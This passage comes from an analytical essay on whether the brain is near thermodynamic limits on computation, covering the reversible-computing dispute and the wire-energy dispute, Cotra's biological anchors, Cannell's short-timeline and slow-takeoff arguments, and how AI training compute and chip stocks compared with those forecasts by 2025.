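In the same footnote, Cannell makes the more serious criticism that the report is confused about the practical limits of analog computing. Carlsmith gives little weight to the 1e19 ceiling for digital multipliers because analog circuits may be much more efficient. He cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that an 8-bit multiplication takes 4 to 8 transistors in analog form and about 3,000 in digital form. But transistor counts leave out the energy each transistor uses, which is Cannell's concern, because a precise analog transistor must pass many charges. At 1 eV per switch, 3,000 digital transistors would use about 3,000 eV before any wiring, which is no worse than Cannell's 6,000 eV for the analog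 version. Cannell has the better argument on this point, at least for machines built from the kinds of parts he considers.

### The dispute over reversible computing

A writer using the name DaemonicSigil challenged those restrictions in 2023, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil agreed that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but argued that a machine can recover most of the energy it used to represent the bit when it erases the bit. The machine only has to lose the 0.02 eV of the Landauer limit, however reliable the bit is. Cannell had taken his reliability formula partly from a paper by Michael Frank. DaemonicSigil pointed out that in one section Frank assumes all the energy is lost, and in the next he explains how to recover some of it.

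Multiplication need not be analog either. A digital multiplier that discards both of its 8-bit inputs erases 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that requires at least 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's minimum. Wires move bits, and moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can in principle recover the energy that set it moving.

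Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose all the energy of each bit, as he says the brain does. In the essay he had mentioned light signals and superconducting wires, but dismissed light as too bulky for short connections on a chip and superconductors as impractical. A commenter objected that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" sounds far stronger than "near the limit unless someone makes reversible computing work". Cannell accepted this and said he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation".

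The concession matters because a law of thermodynamics applies to any future computer, whereas someone could overturn the judgement that superconducting chips are impractical by building a practical one. Cannell's view of the engineering is still close to that of the experts Carlsmith consulted. Riedel was more hopeful than Cannell about software, and thought that rewriting a large program in reversible steps would add only modestly to the time and memory it needs. But Frank himself said that the hardware would be so advanced that today's best devices would look as crude as chiselled stone tablets.

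### What the prize contest found

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had offered the prize for checking Cannell's claims, announced the results in July 2023. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the contest drew more than 100 technically informed comments. DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and a commenter called spxtr each won $150, some of it from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries on whether they brought new technical arguments, so the awards do not settle who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but had since come to think the tile model of wires was "likely invalid". He still found much of what Cannell said about the design of brains and computers sensible.

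The strongest evidence against the tile model was a calculation for an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal goes in at one end, 94 milliwatts come out at the other, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, roughly 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gives for his least reliable wires.

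In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explained why real chips nevertheless come close to Cannell's figure. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be clear enough on the wire, but engineers use the transistor's voltage for both. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a wire carrying about 700 times the necessary voltage uses about 500,000 times the necessary energy. Engineers could avoid this with tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch, some of which exist in laboratories, but Byrnes did not expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

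Cannell had taken the match with real chips as strong evidence for his model. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he showed that it also predicts the electrical capacitance of a wire, about 1.3e-10 farads per metre, and he thought the chance of a coincidence negligible. Byrnes considered it a coincidence, and not a very surprising one, because both calculations combine similar physical constants. The cable supports Byrnes, because a true minimum would apply to thick wires as well as thin ones. So does Ralph Merkle's estimate of the energy a spike uses on an insulated axon, which Cannell cites in a footnote. By Cannell's conversion, it is about 0.04 eV per nanometre, below the lowest wire energy his model allows.

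Losing the minimum energy for wiring weakens Cannell's conclusion only somewhat, because that minimum accounted for at most about a watt and the synapses may need as much again. But it removes his reason for preferring 1e15 operations per second to 1e14, which depended on the energy the wiring needs.

### How large is the gap?

Cannell put the gap at about one order of magnitude, and reports that Yudkowsky put it at six in 2021. Combining figures from both sides suggests how their estimates could differ so much. Ten watts is 6.2e19 eV per second. Dividing this by the number of operations per second gives the energy the brain uses per operation, which can then be compared with Cannell's floor and with DaemonicSigil's.

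| | At 1e15 operations per second | At 1e14 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 62,000 eV | 620,000 eV |
| Compared with Cannell's floor of 6,000 eV | about 10 times | about 100 times |
| Compared with DaemonicSigil's floor of 0.32 eV | about 200,000 times | about 2 million times |

The brain's energy use is five or six orders of magnitude above the digital minimum and one or two above Cannell's analog minimum. The first figure is close to Yudkowsky's, although he may have reached it differently. The choice of minimum changes the result by more than four orders of magnitude, while the disagreement over the number of operations changes it by one.

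Carlsmith's evidence of waste fits Cannell's picture better than it first appears to. A spike uses 6e10 kT, or about 1.6 billion eV, to send one bit to between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so it uses between 160,000 and 1.6 million eV per synapse. That is roughly 30 to 300 times Cannell's floor, which is itself about 200,000 kT. A brain can therefore use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires and still be within two or three orders of magnitude of the best that Cannell thinks a conventional machine could do.

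Cannell's minimum energy per multiplication also conflicts with the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. At 6,000 eV per operation, 1e17 multiplications a second would take about 100 watts, and a 10-watt brain could do at most about 1e16, even if it used no energy for wiring or upkeep. With five-bit synapses and a minimum of 100 eV, however, the maximum rises to about 6e17 and the conflict disappears. Carlsmith's 1e17 is also an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate the brain. Much of it is for calculating how each spike's effect fades, which happens in a living synapse without any arithmetic.

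## What the numbers imply for AI forecasts

### From a count of operations to a working machine

Carlsmith does not predict when AI will match the brain. In his estimates, he also assumes ample memory and bandwidth, which real machines often lack. Eugene Izhikevich, whose model of a firing neuron Carlsmith uses, once simulated a brain whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

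Cannell focuses on memory. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that a single graphics chip (GPU) from 2021 could perform about as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. He estimates that the brain has about 2e14 synapses storing five bits each, for a total of 1e15 bits (125 terabytes), so an engineer would have to spread a brain-sized network over about 1,000 GPUs.

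A thousand GPUs perform about as many operations as 1,000 brains, but they cannot make one mind think 1,000 times faster. A GPU stores the network's weights apart from its processors and must fetch each weight before multiplying by it. Cannell calculates that moving 1e15 bits over three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. This calculation uses his disputed figure for wire energy, but real chips come close to that figure. In the brain, each synapse both stores a weight and multiplies by it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

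GPUs work around the problem by running many copies of the same network at once on different inputs, so that they can use each weight they fetch for many calculations. Cannell's 1,000 GPUs would run about 1,000 copies of one mind at roughly human speed, and buying more GPUs would add more copies. He estimates that each copy would use about a kilowatt of power, or $2,000 a year with cooling, and that renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year.

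Cannell adds that we could train such a network in about a month for about $1 million if we understood what is still unknown about the brain. A thousand copies learning in parallel for a month would together gather about 80 years of experience. Cannell considers parallel experience almost as good as consecutive experience, but that is a big assumption because a learner's later lessons build on its earlier ones.

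### How Cotra turns Carlsmith's figure into a date

Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and multiplies it by ten, because she expects the AI designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. This gives 1e16 FLOP for each second of a model's experience. She then uses several quantities from biology, her "anchors", to estimate the computation needed to train the model.

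Cotra's simplest anchor is the lifetime anchor. A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 1e24 FLOP in that time. Cotra does not expect AI training to be that efficient, so she sets the anchor's median about 1,000 times higher, at roughly 1e27 FLOP.

Three of her other anchors assume that a transformative model would resemble the neural networks of 2020. From the ratio of computation to parameters (adjustable weights) in those networks, she estimates that it would have about 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. She then calculates

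training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

where F is the FLOP per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs. She estimates K and α from existing systems, with α at about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word it may be a second. For learning a new profession it may be years.

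| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 1,000 times the computation in one human upbringing | 5% |
| Short horizon | feedback within seconds or minutes; about 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5e8), but feedback over years | 10% |
| Medium horizon | feedback over hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | feedback over months or years; about 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
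| Evolution | all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons; about 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution used | 10% |

For evolution, she imagines 1e21 worm-like animals alive at any time, each performing 1e4 FLOP/s, over 1e16 seconds.

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the computing power required, and estimated when a developer could afford the reduced amount. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

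Carlsmith's figure affects this result less than the choice of horizon does. A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the training estimate about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. Changing the horizon from one second to a few years changes it a hundred-millionfold. The horizon can't be determined from evidence about spikes or synapses, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

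She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because machine learning systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and the game-playing system AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language that evolution took a long time to find. And if 1e24 FLOP were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative model already, since AlphaStar alone had used about 1e23.

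### Cannell's case for short timelines

Cannell thinks the lifetime anchor is the right one. He told a commenter that his essay supported short timelines because it showed that the brain could not perform many more operations per second than a current GPU. If a brain-sized network needs no more than that, the amount of computation a brain performs during a human upbringing is already affordable. He allowed for "some unknown factor for finding the right design".

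Most of the disagreement with Cotra comes from that factor. She uses the same 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, so Cannell's energy argument gives her no reason to change her forecast. Evidence that artificial networks can learn from about as much experience as a person gets would change it. Steven Byrnes makes an argument of this kind in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He supposes that the brain's learning algorithm differs fundamentally from a deep neural network, and sees no reason why data requirements measured on one should apply to the other. This also weakens Cotra's point about rich companies, because they could not buy an algorithm that nobody had found, though it leaves open when someone will find it.

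In October 2022 Cannell forecast a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. He ranked brains and AI systems by the total computation each performs while learning, and argued that this total predicts their capabilities fairly well. His estimates were 1e17 for a honey bee, 2e21 for a cat, 2e22 for a raven, 3e23 for GPT-3 and 1e25 for a human. The human figure is ten times Cotra's 1e24. Cannell still thought the brain performs about 1e14 synaptic operations a second, but he guessed that matching it with an ordinary network on a GPU would take about 1e16 FLOP/s, because the GPU does the multiplications for every synapse, while most synapses in the brain are idle at any moment.

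The ranking is suggestive, but Cannell chose the examples and judged many of the comparisons himself. For example, he placed a Minecraft-playing system between a cat and a raven, and it is hard to say what evidence would have shown that placement was wrong.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Hans Moravec in 1988. He mainly argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that measuring a resource in one reveals little about how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it once computers can perform as many operations as the brain. How much computation AI needs depends on what its designers know,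 so they may learn to build it with far less than the brain uses, or be unable to build it even with far more. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that high intelligence always takes a lot of computation. He argues that an agent has to predict the results of its actions to steer the future, and that predicting well requires learning a detailed model of the world, which takes heavy computation even with the best methods. This is a good argument against the idea that a superhuman mind could run on very little computation, but it does not show that the amount required is close to the brain's. To support that claim, Cannell has to rely on the similarity between brains and trained networks and on his ranking.

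The record of past forecasts does little to settle the matter. Yudkowsky says Moravec's 1988 book predicted AI for about 2010, while Cannell says it predicted AI for about 2028. Moravec gave an earlier date for a supercomputer and a later one for a personal computer. The method is hard to test if it allows a choice between dates so far apart.

### The argument for a slower takeoff

The argument about takeoff that led Cannell to study efficiency has three steps:

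- Human-level AI needs about as much computation as the brain performs.
- The brain is already near the energy limits of conventional hardware.
- Hardware will therefore have little room to improve once AI reaches human level, so takeoff will be slower.

Carlsmith's report supports none of them, because it doesn't set a minimum on the computation required or examine how close the brain comes to the best possible hardware.

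The claim that AI needs as much computation as the brain rests mainly on the similarity between brains and trained networks, which Cannell takes as a sign that both are close to the best possible. A commenter objected that neurons are too slow to run some efficient methods, and gave the sine function as an example. A programmer who must return a sine within two clock cycles has to store a huge table of answers, but one who has 200 cycles can calculate the answer and store almost nothing. A machine faster than the brain might make similar savings. Engineers have hardly begun to search for such methods, so the success of brain-like networks so far is weak evidence that none exist.

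Whether the brain is near its limits depends on which limits one means, but even if one accepts Cannell's, AI hardware would still have room to improve after AI had matched people. He expects human-level AI to appear first on GPUs, at about a kilowatt per copy. The brain uses 10 watts, so by his figures hardware could still become 100 times more efficient. He expects much of this improvement to come from chips that store and process data in the same place, as synapses do, and thinks these chips could eventually support up to a trillion brain-scale agents. Designing and manufacturing them would take years, so this is still compatible with a slow takeoff.

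Most of the replies to Cannell concern the last step. One commenter observed that brains run on 10 watts because calories were scarce when they evolved, whereas running a GPU at 200 watts costs almost nothing. Birds fly further per calorie than planes, but planes get people from New York to London faster. Unlike a body, which is limited to one brain, a computer can also have a second GPU.

Another commenter listed what might make AI improve within days or months of reaching human level: better code, more training, or more of the same chips. The list left out better chips because they take too long to make. If that is right, the limits of chip efficiency have little to do with whether a fast takeoff happens. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson similarly counts an improved algorithm as if it were extra computation. He guesses that AI able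 to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times more of this "effective compute" than AI that can readily do a fifth of it. Chips are only one way to close that gap. He also points out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', so a modest increase might matter a great deal. Presumably a chimpanzee's neurons are about as energy-efficient as ours.

Cannell conceded that energy was probably not a "taut constraint" on early AI, but argued that it still limits how far a takeoff can go, because the world does not generate enough electricity to run much more artificial computation than all human brains perform together. Three billion copies at a kilowatt each would draw three terawatts, roughly the world's electricity output when he wrote. This limit holds as long as each copy needs a kilowatt, and it may be the most useful part of his argument, since a project approaching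 it would be very hard to miss.

But Cannell's limit is very high. In the same discussion, a commenter compared the staff of SpaceX with an equal number of fourteen-year-olds, who use about as many calories but cannot build rockets. A few million copies of an excellent researcher would be far below the limit and could still change the world quickly.

### Training runs and chips since 2022

The largest training runs have passed the lifetime anchor. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of 1e24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 500 times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human upbringing and 50 times Cannell's. The first models to pass 1e24 FLOP, in 2022, were much less capable than an educated adult at most kinds of work, so the unadjusted lifetime figure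 was too low for the methods of the time. Cotra's adjusted median of 1e27 FLOP has held up much better, although she gave that anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

Cotra's larger anchors are harder to judge because they estimate the compute that training would have needed with 2020 algorithms, and a FLOP achieved more in 2025. But the dates she drew from them now look too late. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander writes that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from scale. Cannell's date of 2032 fits the current range better than her original date.

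Chips now perform more operations and hold more memory, but they still have too little memory for their speed, as Cannell described. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip of 2025, performs about 4.5e15 8-bit operations per second, more than four times the central estimate for a brain. It has at most 192 gigabytes of memory, so holding Cannell's 125 terabytes would still take about 650 B200s. At full capacity, those chips could run nearly 3,000 copies of a brain-sized model.

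Cannell also projected that GPUs would surpass the combined computing power of all human brains in about a decade. At 1e15 operations per second each, eight billion brains total 8e24. He estimated Nvidia's 2021 output at 5e21 operations per second, equal to five million brains, and assumed what he called 200% growth a year. His dates work out only if he meant that output would double each year. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip that performs about 2e15 8-bit operations per second. That stock could perform about 3e22 operations per second, equal to 30 million brains, but Epoch's estimate, unlike Cannell's, excludes gaming cards.

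The stock would have to double about eight more times to catch up. Catching up by 2032 would take a doubling roughly every nine months, close to its recent pace. At that pace, each tenfold change in the estimate for a single brain moves the date by about two and a half years, so even the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range would move it by only about a decade.
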